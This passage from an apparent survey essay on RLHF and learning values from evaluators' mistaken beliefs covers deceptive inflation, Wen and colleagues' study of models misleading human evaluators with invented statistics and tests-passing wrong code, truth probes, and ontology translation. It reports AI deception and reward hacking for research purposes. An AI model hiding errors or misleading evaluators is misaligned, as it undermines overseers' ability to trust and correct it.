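If half of all attempts succeed, an assistant that leaves errors visible has an average return of 1.5, both true and apparent. One that hides errors has a true average of 0 but an apparent average of 2.25, so RLHF trains the assistant to hide them. A more suspicious evaluator would prevent this. With these numbers, hiding errors has the lower apparent return once the evaluator puts the probability of a hidden failure above 50%. Lang and colleagues trained agents on a version of this example with simulated evaluators, and the agents' behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted.

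They define two kinds of failure. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates a policy's returns, counting underestimates as zero, and let E⁻ be the average underestimate, counting overestimates as zero. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if its E⁺ and J_obs are both higher, whether or not it intends to deceive. The assistant that hides errors has an E⁺ of 2.25, compared with 0 for the one that doesn't.

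A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower E⁻ than the reference policy but also a lower J, meaning that it reduces the evaluator's underestimation but performs worse overall. For example, an assistant might print pages of unwanted detail because the evaluator could mistake a silent success for idleness. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next week's.

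Their main theorem states that at least one of these failures must occur whenever RLHF goes wrong in this setting. The proof is short. By definition,

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

If the policy that RLHF favours does not maximise J, and a truly optimal policy does not maximise J_obs, then the favoured policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the optimal one. Its E⁺ − E⁻ must therefore be higher. Either its E⁺ is higher, which together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which together with the lower J is overjustification. The result also covers direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

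An algorithm given the evaluator's beliefs could interpret the feedback better. Lang and colleagues prove that the feedback would then determine the return function up to a constant and a remainder they call the ambiguity. The ambiguity is the set of changes to the returns that some reward function could produce and that average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors. The feedback therefore determines only the average value of the two cases, weighted by the evaluator's beliefs, just as the labels for the split variable determined only w_a + w_b. A return function that puts a very high value on success with errors suppressed fits equally well if it puts a correspondingly low value on success without suppression.

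In four test cases, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version given the simulated evaluator's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case was ambiguous. They also prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the returns, as long as there is no ambiguity. Specifying a real person's beliefs about every possible sequence of states is infeasible, and Lang and Forré later proposed modelling beliefs about a limited set of features.

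Evaluators could also ask the system about what they cannot observe. Lang and colleagues note that this requires translating from the network's ontology into a human one. This is the problem of the two reporters, which they described as unsolved in 2024.

### How much training misleads real evaluators

These results concern simulated evaluators with known beliefs. Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured the effect on human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one task, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose one of two answers to a question and argued for its choice. An evaluator then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and an evaluator had ten minutes to test it. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers for the first task and 10 students who knew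 Python for the second. They earned more money for correct decisions.

The question-answering model was trained in two ways, once with a reward model that had learned from general votes on a website where people compare chatbots, and once with a reward model that had learned from judgements of answers and arguments like those in the task. For programming there were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This imitates the evaluators, who wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program. The table gives the evaluators' overall error rate and the rate at which they approved wrong outputs on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

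| Task and reward | Error rate before | Error rate after | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while correctness hardly improved. In the second row, evaluators did worse than chance after training. Carelessness does not explain this, because evaluators used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

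The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. They invented statistics and quotations that evaluators found convincing, and their arguments no longer contradicted themselves. Their wrong programs became harder to read and passed every test that the evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but only the original model's program failed the evaluator's first test.

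Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This is good evidence that the damage came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general. The models had only 7 billion parameters and the time limits were tight, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems or about experts with more time. But Wen and colleagues point out that the public votes used to train and rank chatbots often come from anonymous users who spend about a minute on each vote.

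### Do networks encode facts that their scores ignore?

A reward model could learn to score apparent correctness even if its embedding contains information about actual correctness. Researchers usually look for such information with a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal activations as input.

Language models' activations contain information about correctness. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) ran a language model on mathematics problems, averaged its activations over each solution, and fitted a linear classifier to labels of correct and incorrect reasoning. The classifier was right about 80% of the time at every layer. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) describes a probe whose predictions matched actual success rates reasonably well, and better in larger models. The 80% result shows that a linear head can separate correct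 solutions from incorrect ones when its labels are based on the right answers, but a head trained on mistaken human ratings would not necessarily learn the same direction.

In 2024, Wen and colleagues adapted a probe that had scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, at detecting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. The adapted probe did little better than chance on programs from their own RLHF-trained model. The original version learns from an assistant answering "yes" or "no" to whether it is a helpful AI, so it may detect something closer to deliberate misbehaviour than to error. The probe's failure does not show that the network lacks information about which programs work.

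Reward models respond to some facts. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tracks a reward model's score word by word through answers to a question about the capital of Italy. The score jumps when "Rome" appears and falls if the answer continues with a wrong detail, such as calling Rome the City of Love. But evaluators know these facts too, so a model of their beliefs would produce the same scores. A better test would be to train a reward model on ratings known to be mistaken and then probe its embedding for the truth. None of the studies described here did this.

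Engineers can also base the reward on automatic checks of factual claims instead of an evaluator's opinion. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compares several such rewards. Adding claims that were true but irrelevant to the question could raise one of them. When the rewards scored the outputs of every method, they disagreed with one another and with standard benchmarks. One reward ranked the original model's answers above those of the model trained to maximise it. Such a reward does not depend on what an evaluator believes, but it is still a proxy for an answer that is both true and useful.

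### Eliciting the truth without human labels

If a base network already distinguishes true statements from false ones, engineers might find that distinction without asking anyone for labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do this by searching for labels that a pretrained model finds coherent. For a set D of labelled examples, their score is

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D).

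P(D) is the sum of the log-probabilities the model assigns to each label given all the others. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked "true", and α sets the balance between the two terms. The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight, and adds or revises one label at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it. The model then trains on the resulting labels.

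The method worked as well as training on correct labels for mathematical solutions and common misconceptions. It beat training on crowdworkers' labels at judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless. Guessing an author's gender from blog posts was the most relevant test for overcoming evaluators' limits, because the truth is known and people are bad at the task. Human annotators were right 60% of the time, while the method reached 80%, the same as training on correct labels.

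The method also labelled 5,000 pairs of responses without human labels, and a reward model trained on those pairs was used to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with professional human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. A reward model judged both assistants, so the result cannot show whether the assistant's answers were truer or only looked better.

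In one experiment designed to make the method fail, the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than chance, because the model does not associate mentioning the sun with being a good poem. Unsupervised elicitation can recover only a concept that the model already connects with the question. Truth may be such a concept, but so may "what most people would say", which is also coherent and seldom contradicts itself, and the score U does not distinguish between the two.

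Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when another concept stands out more than truth. They compared prompting methods with several kinds of probe. One kind needs no labels and looks for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get confident, opposite values. A person's belief also reverses when the statement is negated, so it meets this condition just as truth does. Another kind follows Christiano and colleagues' first idea of training on easy questions and hoping the probe also works on hard ones. The easy questions were about which of two numbers is larger.

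In one test, each mathematics problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt described a character who agreed with one of them, picked at random. In another, political statements could be sorted by whether they were true or by which side they favoured. Performance fell most when the distracting feature was most prominent. When the task was to sort the political statements by truth, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead.

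Two further tests removed other features that had made earlier experiments easier. The first varied the share of correct solutions or safe computer commands in the training set, sometimes up to 100%, as might happen when engineers look for rare failures. The second mixed mathematics with statements of political values, which have no agreed answer and so should get middling scores. Every existing method did significantly worse on these datasets than on ordinary ones, and none was reliable on any of the three challenges. Combining several predictors, or mixing labelled easy examples with unlabelled hard ones, helped only partly.

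These results are consistent with the successes of 2025, which came from datasets where the intended concept was probably the most prominent one, but they show how much depends on that condition. The models in the 2026 tests had 8 or 70 billion parameters and had to answer without reasoning step by step, so stronger models might do better. But a stronger model may also represent human opinion more clearly, which would help a human simulator as much as a direct translator.

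Canavan and colleagues could detect these failures because they had the correct answers. They even used those answers to decide which end of a label-free probe's scale meant "true". Engineers could not do either for questions that no evaluator can answer.

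## Can the evaluator's own concepts and beliefs be modelled?

When nobody can supply correct labels, a learner may still be able to use mistaken ones. An evaluator who wrongly thinks the robot hand has grasped the ball may give the clip a high rating. Although the rating is misleading about the clip, it is evidence that the evaluator approves of grasping the ball. To infer this, the learner needs a model of the evaluator, including their concepts and what they believed when they gave the rating.

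### Whose ontology should the values use?

A person and a machine can take the same actions and receive the same observations but have different ontologies, O_H and O_M, each with its own states and predictions. A learner can express the person's values as a utility function over either ontology.

IRL does not distinguish the person's ontology from the machine's, O_M, so it assumes the person plans in O_M. This causes errors when people act on mistaken beliefs about the world.

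In 1840, surgeons routinely operated with unwashed hands because they did not know that bacteria cause infections. Suppose a learner with a modern model of disease observes one of these surgeons. In the learner's ontology, washing takes a minute and saves lives. Maximum-entropy IRL allows for mistakes but treats serious ones as rare. If washing were worth 5 units of reward to the surgeon, the model would predict that he skips it less than 1% of the time. He skips it every time, so the learner infers that he cares little whether patients live.

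A better model of human error would include the surgeon's ignorance of bacteria and its effect on the surgeon's choices. But such a model has to describe the surgeon's ontology and relate the surgeon's goals to the machine's variables, so the learner still has to model O_H. With a simpler model of error, the learner learns the wrong values.

The learner could instead infer O_H directly, together with a utility function U_H over it and a model of how the person turns both into actions. But many combinations fit the same behaviour. A surgeon who has never heard of bacteria and cares about patients acts just like one who knows about bacteria and doesn't care, or one who knows, cares and always forgets. The learner has to choose between these using its prior assumptions about people. Without a much better science of the mind, those assumptions will probably give the correct combination a probability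 close to zero.

Suppose the inference succeeds anyway. The machine could then use its results in three ways:

1. It could imitate the person, using its model of their behaviour.
2. It could search for the plan with the highest U_H, using O_H to predict what each plan will do.
3. It could translate U_H into its own ontology and plan there, with U_M(s) = E[U_H(T(s))]. T is a probabilistic map from O_M to O_H, of the kind de Blanc proposed.

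A machine that imitates the surgeon doesn't wash its hands, because the surgeon doesn't. A machine that plans in the surgeon's ontology, O_H, can search better than the surgeon, but its model of the world is no more accurate. Better search is enough to solve a logic puzzle whose solution a person can check but not find. In surgery, it might turn up a faster way to tie off an artery, but the machine would never recommend washing to prevent infection. Only a machine that translates the surgeon's goals into its own ontology can combine them with a model of the world that includes bacteria.

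The translation would have to be extremely reliable. Many things people value, such as autonomy, are abstract, and the machine's model may have no similar variable, because a concept can matter to people without helping to predict anything. The machine's search also favours plans that T overrates, as the diamond agent's search would. If T badly overrates one plan in a million, a machine that compares ten million plans will find about ten of these and probably choose one.

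People could inspect the plan before the machine carries it out, but they would need a prediction of the plan's results in terms they understand. If the prediction is made in O_H, it omits any consequence for which O_H has no variable, and if it is made in O_M, it has to be translated for them, which relies on T again.

### Values as functions of latent variables

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth traces these difficulties to the inputs of human values. He models a person as an ideal reasoner who maximises expected utility, with a world model of causally linked variables. Most of these variables are latent. People see light and hear sound, infer from these that there are trees, cars and other people with feelings, and have a utility that depends on the things they infer.

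The inputs to such a utility function are hard to specify. People want strangers to be happy, and merely believing that they are would not be enough. Their utility therefore seems to depend on the actual world, including parts they will never observe. But its inputs are defined only within their own world models. For example, someone may value the happiness of ghosts, but if there are no ghosts, nothing in the world corresponds to that variable. The pointers problem is to find which things in the world, or in another agent's model, a person's latent variables correspond to, and to define what "correspond" means.

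A machine trying to help such a person may predict badly if it uses the person's world model, but if it uses its own model, the variables that determine the person's utility may not exist in it. Improving the machine's model does not solve this problem, because the designers cannot choose the person's model.

*The Pointers Problem* connects several familiar failures to this one cause. Suppose a system asks someone to rank possible worlds from pictures, and in some of these worlds a genocide is taking place in a distant country. The person ranks such a world low if the pictures include a news report of mass graves, but otherwise doesn't notice the genocide. The system may then learn that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news. It could instead describe its possible actions and ask people to rank those, but then they would have to predict the consequences themselves, perhaps without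 the necessary concepts. Genetic engineering, for example, might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's world model. Behaviour is an incomplete guide too, because the system can't infer from people's choices how much they value the happiness of strangers whom those choices never affect.

Some latent variables are easier to match than ghosts. Trees recur all over the Earth, and studying one tree gives information about others. Even an alien with a very different world model would have reason to represent trees, because doing so helps with prediction. The same is probably true of diamond. Concepts are hard to match when they matter to people but have little predictive use, or when they rest on a mistake.

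When a concept rests on a mistake, comparing the two world models may not settle what should replace it. Suppose someone justifies almost all their values by the wish to please their dead ancestors, who they believe are watching. If they learn that nobody is watching, they might abandon those values, keep them without the old justification, keep them with a more abstract idea of pleasing their ancestors, or revise only the values that the belief had distorted. A machine could reasonably find out which concepts people have, adjust them in ways people would endorse on reflection, and use the adjusted concepts. But it would need to model how people revise their concepts as well as the concepts themselves.

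Wentworth defines the problem for an idealised reasoner and does not offer a way to solve it. Real people forget things and contradict themselves, which makes the problem harder.

### A mathematical model of mistaken beliefs

Lang and Forré give a more precise account of one part of the problem, which is how to learn values from an evaluator who misunderstands what a system did. They start with a set of features Ω that matter to the evaluator. For each trajectory ξ, λ(ξ) is a list of numbers that records how much of each feature the trajectory really contains. They call λ the ontology, because it describes behaviour in the evaluator's terms. If R lists the value of one unit of each feature, the true return is

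G(ξ) = ⟨λ(ξ), R⟩,

which is the usual weighted sum of features, with R as the weights.

The new element is the feature belief function, ε. The list ε(ξ) records how much of each feature the evaluator believes the trajectory contains. The evaluator's feedback depends on this belief:

F(ξ) = ⟨ε(ξ), R⟩.

The evaluator has the same values R in both formulas and may simply be wrong about the features.

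Lang and colleagues' earlier theory required the evaluator's probability for every possible sequence of states. A clip with 100 steps and 10 possible states at each step has 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. But if the return is a weighted sum of features, the evaluator's expected return depends only on the expected amount of each feature, so with two features, ε is two numbers per clip.

The robot hand shows how this works. Suppose the features are "grasped" and "hovering", where hovering means that the hand is in front of the ball without touching it. The evaluator values a grasp at 1 and hovering at 0, so R = (1, 0), but the learner doesn't know this. The evaluator rates three clips:

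| Clip | Camera | What happened, λ | What the evaluator believes, ε | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Front | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | Front | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 3 | Side | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |

An ordinary learner treats the evaluator's beliefs as correct. From clips 1 and 2, it infers that grasping and hovering are both worth 1. Adding clip 3 gives it two contradictory ratings of hovering, and a least-squares fit assigns hovering a value of 0.5.

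A learner given ε gets the same equation, R_grasped = 1, from clips 1 and 2, because the evaluator thought both clips showed a grasp. Neither rating gives any information about hovering, so the learner remains uncertain about the true return of clip 2. Clip 3 adds the equation R_hovering = 0, which lets the learner infer that clip 2 has a true return of 0, even though the evaluator rated it 1 and never corrected the rating.

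If the evaluator had compared clips instead of rating them, the answers would show only differences between ratings. A clip that the evaluator believes shows neither feature would supply the missing zero point.

### When does feedback determine the values?

Two lists of values, R and R′, produce the same feedback if their difference v = R′ − R satisfies ⟨ε(ξ), v⟩ = 0 for every trajectory. This ambiguity is harmless if v also makes no difference to the true returns. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when this is always so, meaning that

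⟨ε(ξ), v⟩ = 0 for every ξ implies ⟨λ(ξ), v⟩ = 0 for every ξ.

The feedback then determines the return function exactly. With only front views, the model is incomplete because the change v = (0, 1) raises the true return of clip 2 from 0 to 1 without affecting the feedback. Adding the side view makes the model complete. Designers could also complete it by restricting R in advance, for example if they already knew that hovering was worth nothing.

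When Ω is finite and designers place no restriction on R, completeness holds exactly when every list λ(ξ) is a weighted combination of the lists ε(ξ). This means that the evaluators' beliefs must vary in all the ways that real outcomes do, but they don't have to be accurate.

For example, suppose the evaluator sees two blurred clips. They think the chance of a grasp is 70% in one and 90% in the other, and that the hand is otherwise hovering. Their beliefs are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.1), and their ratings are 0.7 and 0.9. Only R = (1, 0) fits both ratings, even if the hand was actually hovering in both clips. A learner can therefore infer the right values from an evaluator who is never certain and often wrong, if it is given the evaluator's exact beliefs.

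Small errors can spoil this calculation. If the evaluator rates the first blurred clip 0.8 instead of 0.7, the inferred value of hovering rises from 0 to 0.45. The effect is large because the two beliefs are so similar that the learner has to rely on a small difference between ratings.

An error in the belief model can do more damage. Return to clips 1 and 2, where the evaluator is sure of seeing a grasp both times. Suppose the engineers wrongly assume that the evaluator had a 10% suspicion of hovering in clip 2, so they set ε to (0.9, 0.1). Clip 1 gives R_grasped = 1, and the rating of clip 2 then gives

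0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × R_hovering = 1,

so R_hovering = 1. This is the same mistake the ordinary learner made. The wrong belief model is worse than an incomplete one in an important respect, because it appears complete and gives the engineers no warning. Lang and colleagues' earlier guarantee, that small errors in the assumed beliefs have small effects, does not apply because the true beliefs leave the value of hovering ambiguous.

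### What if the engineers don't know the evaluator's features?

Nobody can list all the features that matter to a person. Lang and Forré therefore relax the requirement to know λ and ε exactly. Suppose the engineers use another set of features, with their own functions λ̂ and ε̂. This model covers the true one if, for every possible R, it has some list of values R̂ that gives the same returns and the same feedback:

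⟨λ̂(ξ), R̂⟩ = ⟨λ(ξ), R⟩ and ⟨ε̂(ξ), R̂⟩ = ⟨ε(ξ), R⟩ for every ξ.

They prove that if the engineers' model covers the true model and is itself complete, learning with it recovers the correct return function, even if the engineers never learn what Ω contains. Coverage ensures that at least one R̂ fits the feedback and gives the right returns, and completeness ensures that every other R̂ that fits the feedback gives the same returns.

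One way to obtain a covering model is through a linear ontology translation, a single matrix L that converts the engineers' features into the evaluator's:

λ(ξ) = L λ̂(ξ) and ε(ξ) = L ε̂(ξ).

If L exists, the engineers' model can represent any R as R̂ = LᵀR, where Lᵀ is the transpose of L. The engineers don't need to know L, since they can fit R̂ to the feedback directly.

Suppose the engineers' features for the robot hand are "held by the fingertips", "held in the palm" and "hovering". A grasp is the sum of the first two, so a linear translation exists, and R = (1, 0) becomes R̂ = (1, 1, 0). When an evaluator watches clip 2 from the front and can't tell which grip the hand is using, ε̂ is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The predicted feedback is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the predicted return is 0, both of which are correct.

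The translation fails if the engineers instead record separately whether the left and right fingers touch the ball. The hand grasps the ball only when both fingers touch it, so each finger alone must contribute 0 but the two together must contribute 1, which no weighted sum can do. Adding a feature for "both fingers touch" would solve the problem. The same L must also work for both beliefs and facts. If the engineers' features represented a believed grasp differently from a real one, values learned from the beliefs could not be applied to the facts.

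Adding features makes it easier to cover the true model but harder to achieve completeness. If fingertip grips and palm grips are separate features, feedback on front views determines only that their values sum to 2. To learn each value, the engineers need clips in which the evaluator can see the grip, even though the evaluator may not care about the difference. The delivery robot had the same problem when its variable for deliveries split in two. A model with 4,000 features has 4,000 unknown values, and evaluators' beliefs have to vary in every direction in which outcomes can differ.

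### Could a network supply the beliefs?

Lang and Forré suggest taking these features from a foundation model, a large network with broad pretraining, such as a language model. The network's internal activations when it processes the whole trajectory could serve as λ̂. Engineers could then adapt the network to mimic the evaluator's beliefs and use the adapted version's activations as ε̂. They would fit a linear reward head to human feedback using ε̂, then score behaviour by applying the same head to λ̂.

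This is a small change to a standard reward model, which has a single embedding and therefore treats what evaluators believe happened as what did happen. The proposal is preliminary, and it would work only if every concept that matters to the evaluator corresponded to a fixed direction in the network's activations. The probes that recognised correct mathematical solutions make this plausible for some concepts, but Canavan and colleagues' failures suggest that a direction for truth can be hard to distinguish from others. The adapted network would also have to make exactly the mistakes that people make. For example, it should accept as real the invented quotations that convinced Wen and colleagues' evaluators, but it should detect tricks that people would notice.

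Engineers could partly check this by asking evaluators what they think the hand is doing and comparing the answers with what the adapted network represents. They could also check λ̂ in a simulator. Outside simulators, that check requires someone to know what really happened, and evaluators' mistakes matter most when nobody knows this.

The theory assumes that the return is a weighted sum of features, that the feedback follows the evaluator's beliefs exactly, and that the learner knows λ and ε or has features that cover them. To know λ for clip 2, the learner must know that the hand is hovering when the picture appears to show a grasp, and be able to express this in the evaluator's terms. For the guarded diamond, it would have to know that the vault contains a fake. The mathematics shows how to learn values once the learner has both facts and beliefs in suitable features, but the network must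 find those features.

### Other ways to allow for what evaluators believe

Engineers could also estimate how reliable each answer is without modelling the belief behind it. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024) proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry model to account for the annotators' knowledge and judgement. The adjustment is meant to complement existing strategies, such as asking annotators only easy questions or giving them an AI assistant.

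A simple adjustment of this kind would multiply the difference in reward by a reliability factor β:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B)))).

If β is close to 0, the model treats the evaluator's choice as little better than a coin toss, so the answer has little influence on the learned reward. Choosing β requires much less knowledge of the evaluator than specifying ε does, but makes less use of the answer. A low β for clip 2 would reduce the influence of the misleading rating, whereas a belief model would use the same rating as good evidence about the value of a grasp. The value of β also doesn't show the direction of an error. If evaluators consistently prefer a wrong answer, a positive β still moves the learned reward toward that answer, only more slowly.

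Evaluators also have beliefs about the agent they are training. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) propose that an evaluator's preferences depend partly on what the evaluator thinks the agent is capable of. They include these beliefs in a new model of preferences, ask which beliefs an evaluator should ideally have, and derive a bound on the error of the final policy.

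For example, suppose an evaluator compares two short clips of the delivery robot. One ends with the robot at the foot of a staircase, and the other with it waiting for the lift. Climbing the stairs safely is worth 4, falling is worth −4, and waiting for the lift is worth 1. If the evaluator thinks the robot will climb safely with probability p, the stairs are worth 4p − 4(1 − p) = 8p − 4, which exceeds 1 only when p is above 62.5%. Two evaluators who have the same values and agree about everything in both clips can therefore give opposite answers if only one of them puts p above 62.5%. An ordinary reward model would misrepresent this as a difference in values, and so would a model that includes only the evaluator's beliefs about what happened in the clip.

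### Is a mismatch in ontology just another kind of human error?

Christiano defines the easy goal inference problem as working out what people want, given unlimited computing power and unlimited data about their behaviour. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, he urges IRL researchers to pay particular attention to modelling people's mistakes and to the difficulty of finding a better policy than the one they are learning from. He also doubts that ontology identification deserves separate work. He expects that any credible way to infer goals would resolve the ontology mismatch incidentally, whereas solving ontology identification would do little to explain people's mistakes.

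A short piece of algebra supports the idea that translating between ontologies can be treated as part of modelling a person's mistakes. Let d be a planner, a rule that turns a person's utility function U_H into behaviour π = d(U_H), mistakes included. Suppose a translation T converts U_H into a utility function U_M over the machine's states without losing information. We can define a new planner, d′, that translates U_M back into U_H and then applies d. Then d′(U_M) = π, so the same behaviour appears to come from someone who has values in the machine's ontology and an odd way of making mistakes.

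The ratings in the guarded diamond example fit two descriptions equally well. The evaluator's picture of the vault may lack the variables needed to describe the theft, or the evaluator may care about the real diamond but have a bias towards approving convincing videos.

But rewriting the problem this way does not make it easier. To construct d′, someone has to know T, or find its equivalent while studying human mistakes. The family of possible planners is also far too large for anyone to identify the right one from behaviour alone. It includes a planner under which whatever people do is what they want.

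A translation also has uses that don't involve human error. Engineers might want to know whether a system is considering how to deceive them, or whether they have correctly interpreted one of its neurons. A designer might want a machine to perform a concrete physical task, such as making diamonds, without learning human values in general. A reliable translation for the vault would also let engineers tell the evaluators about the theft before asking for a rating, which would remove this particular mistake without the need to model it.

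Christiano's deeper worry is that goal inference may have no well-defined answer, because a person's behaviour doesn't determine which parts of it express their values and which are mistakes. If so, he argues, researchers should look for methods that don't require goal inference. The ones he knows of rely on predictions of human behaviour, which engineers can test, and they also avoid ontology identification. But methods that imitate people or plan with human world models work well only if people, perhaps with help, can understand the world as well as the machine does. In the 2021 report on the guarded diamond, Christiano and colleagues doubted that people always could.

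Lang and Forré's notation helps separate the two questions. A learner given λ but not ε can detect that the hand was hovering in clip 2, but it treats the high rating as correct and learns to reward hovering. A learner given ε but not λ can infer from all three clips that the evaluator values grasping and not hovering, but it can't determine whether clip 2 shows grasping or hovering. Christiano is right that a full model of the evaluator's mistakes would include both λ and ε, since a mistake is a difference between what someone believes and what is true. A model that only predicts ratings can be accurate without λ, and it would give clip 2 a score of 1.

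## Can a reward be carried over automatically when the representation changes?

Each time engineers replace an agent's world model, the agent has to express what it has learned about an evaluator's values in the new model's terms. Asking people to rate everything again would be slow, and the agent may revise its model when nobody is available to ask. Researchers have therefore looked for automatic methods. The agent could translate its new states into its old ones, fit a new reward to stored ratings, or rely on concepts that every good model of the world would share.

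### Translating new states into old ones

De Blanc proposed using numerical search to find a translation T that lets the agent keep its old utility function. T is a table with a row for each of the n₀ old states and a column for each of the n₁ new ones. Each column lists the probabilities of the old states given one new state.

He wanted T to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. T should pair each state with its counterpart when the models have exactly the same structure, and come close to such a pairing when the structures are nearly the same.

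To measure how close it comes, he adds a second table, S, which translates old states into new ones. The agent can then predict the result of an action in the new model by translating its current state into the old model, applying the action there and translating the result back. If the translations are good, this gives almost the same prediction as using the new model directly, and the same method works in reverse for the old model. The two models' predictions of what the sensors will show should also match after translation.

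Let P₀ˣ and P₁ˣ be the transition probabilities for action x in the old and new models, and let A₀ and A₁ be the probabilities of each sensor reading in each state. De Blanc's search looks for the T and S that minimise

Σₓ D(P₁ˣ ‖ S P₀ˣ T) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀ T) + Σₓ D(P₀ˣ ‖ T P₁ˣ S) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ S).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the tables. It measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and is zero when they are equal. The sensor terms here follow de Blanc's verbal description, because his printed formula has an extra factor in those terms that makes the table sizes incompatible.

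He tried the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four positions, and it can step left or right. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best of ten searches from random starting points gave this translation:

| New position | Old position | Utility |
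|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about 50% each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent's goal is still to stand at the right end, as almost anyone would expect. But the example is favourable because the agent can observe the goal directly. If T gave the new right end zero probability of being the old one, the translated model would give zero probability to an observation the agent actually makes there, and D would be infinite.

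A goal in the middle of the corridor is harder to carry over. Suppose the agent originally wanted to stand at position 3. The same table gives new position 3 a utility of about 0.5 and new position 4 a utility of 1, so the agent goes to position 4. That is correct if the programmers meant "one step from the right end" and wrong if they meant "two steps from the left end". Both descriptions fit position 3 in the original four-position corridor. The search worked by matching predictions, which contain no information about which one the programmers meant.

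The method also cannot preserve a distinction that makes no difference to predictions. Suppose the old model has one state for an original vase and another for a replica that looks the same and responds identically to every action. A translation that swaps them scores as well as the correct one. If the owner values only the original, the agent has an even chance of protecting the wrong vase. This ambiguity follows from de Blanc's requirement that state names should not matter.

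De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and presents it as a way to open the subject. It is defined only for models with finitely many states, and it assumes that the sensors, actions and time step length stay the same. His search found several local optima, translations that no small change would improve but that are not the best overall. The method is also intractable for large models. If both models had as many states as Abbeel and Ng's grid of 16,384 squares, T alone would have about 268 million entries. An agent like DreamerV3 has far too many latent states to list.

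### Refitting the reward to stored labels

De Blanc's closing remarks mention an alternative in which the programmers give utilities for only some states of a single model and the agent generalises to the rest. This is close to what reward learning does, and it suggests that keeping the labelled examples and learning the reward again would be a simpler way to handle a new model. Soares had this in mind when he suggested that a system with a better world model could reinterpret its old training data.

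To carry a reward over automatically, the engineers need to have stored the raw observations, such as the original camera images, so that the new model can compute its own features for every labelled example. If they kept only the old feature lists, the new model has nothing to re-encode, because an entry such as "three packages delivered" is a single number.

Let Φ be a table with one row of new features for each labelled example, and let y be the list of their ratings. A head w fits the ratings if Φw = y. If a nonzero list v satisfies Φv = 0, then w + v fits equally well. The labels therefore determine the reward of a new state s only if φ(s) is a weighted sum of the rows of Φ. When the delivery robot's variable split in two, every row had the form (a, a), so the labels determined the reward of (5, 5) but not of (3, 0).

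Engineers can run this check on a new state without asking anyone to rate it, and so get a warning when the old labels don't cover the case. In a large embedding, however, nearly every new state would trigger the warning. With 4,000 features and 1,000 labels, for example, the labels leave at least 3,000 independent directions undetermined, and a new state will almost always differ from the labelled ones in some of them. Most of these differences won't matter to anyone, but engineers can't tell from the algebra which ones will.

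Refitting can also lose something the old reward got right. Soares retells a parable about a classifier meant to detect tanks hidden among trees. The photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny day, so the classifier learned to recognise brightness. An earlier network that represented tanks prominently and brightness weakly might have learned the intended rule from the same photographs. A new network that represents brightness more prominently could fit every label and still learn the wrong rule.

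One precaution is to keep the old network running for a while, let it score new observations, and use those scores as extra labels. This passes on whatever the old reward had learned beyond its original labels, including its mistakes. It doesn't help with packages left for absent staff, because the old network has one variable where the new one has two.

Experiments with reward models show how much the learned reward depends on the network as well as the labels. Eisenstein and colleagues and Christian and colleagues each fitted one set of labels to several pretrained networks. Refitting a reward after the representation changes involves the same step, although neither group studied an agent that revises its own world model. The reward carried over well where the labels were dense and much less reliably elsewhere.

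### Concepts that any good model would contain

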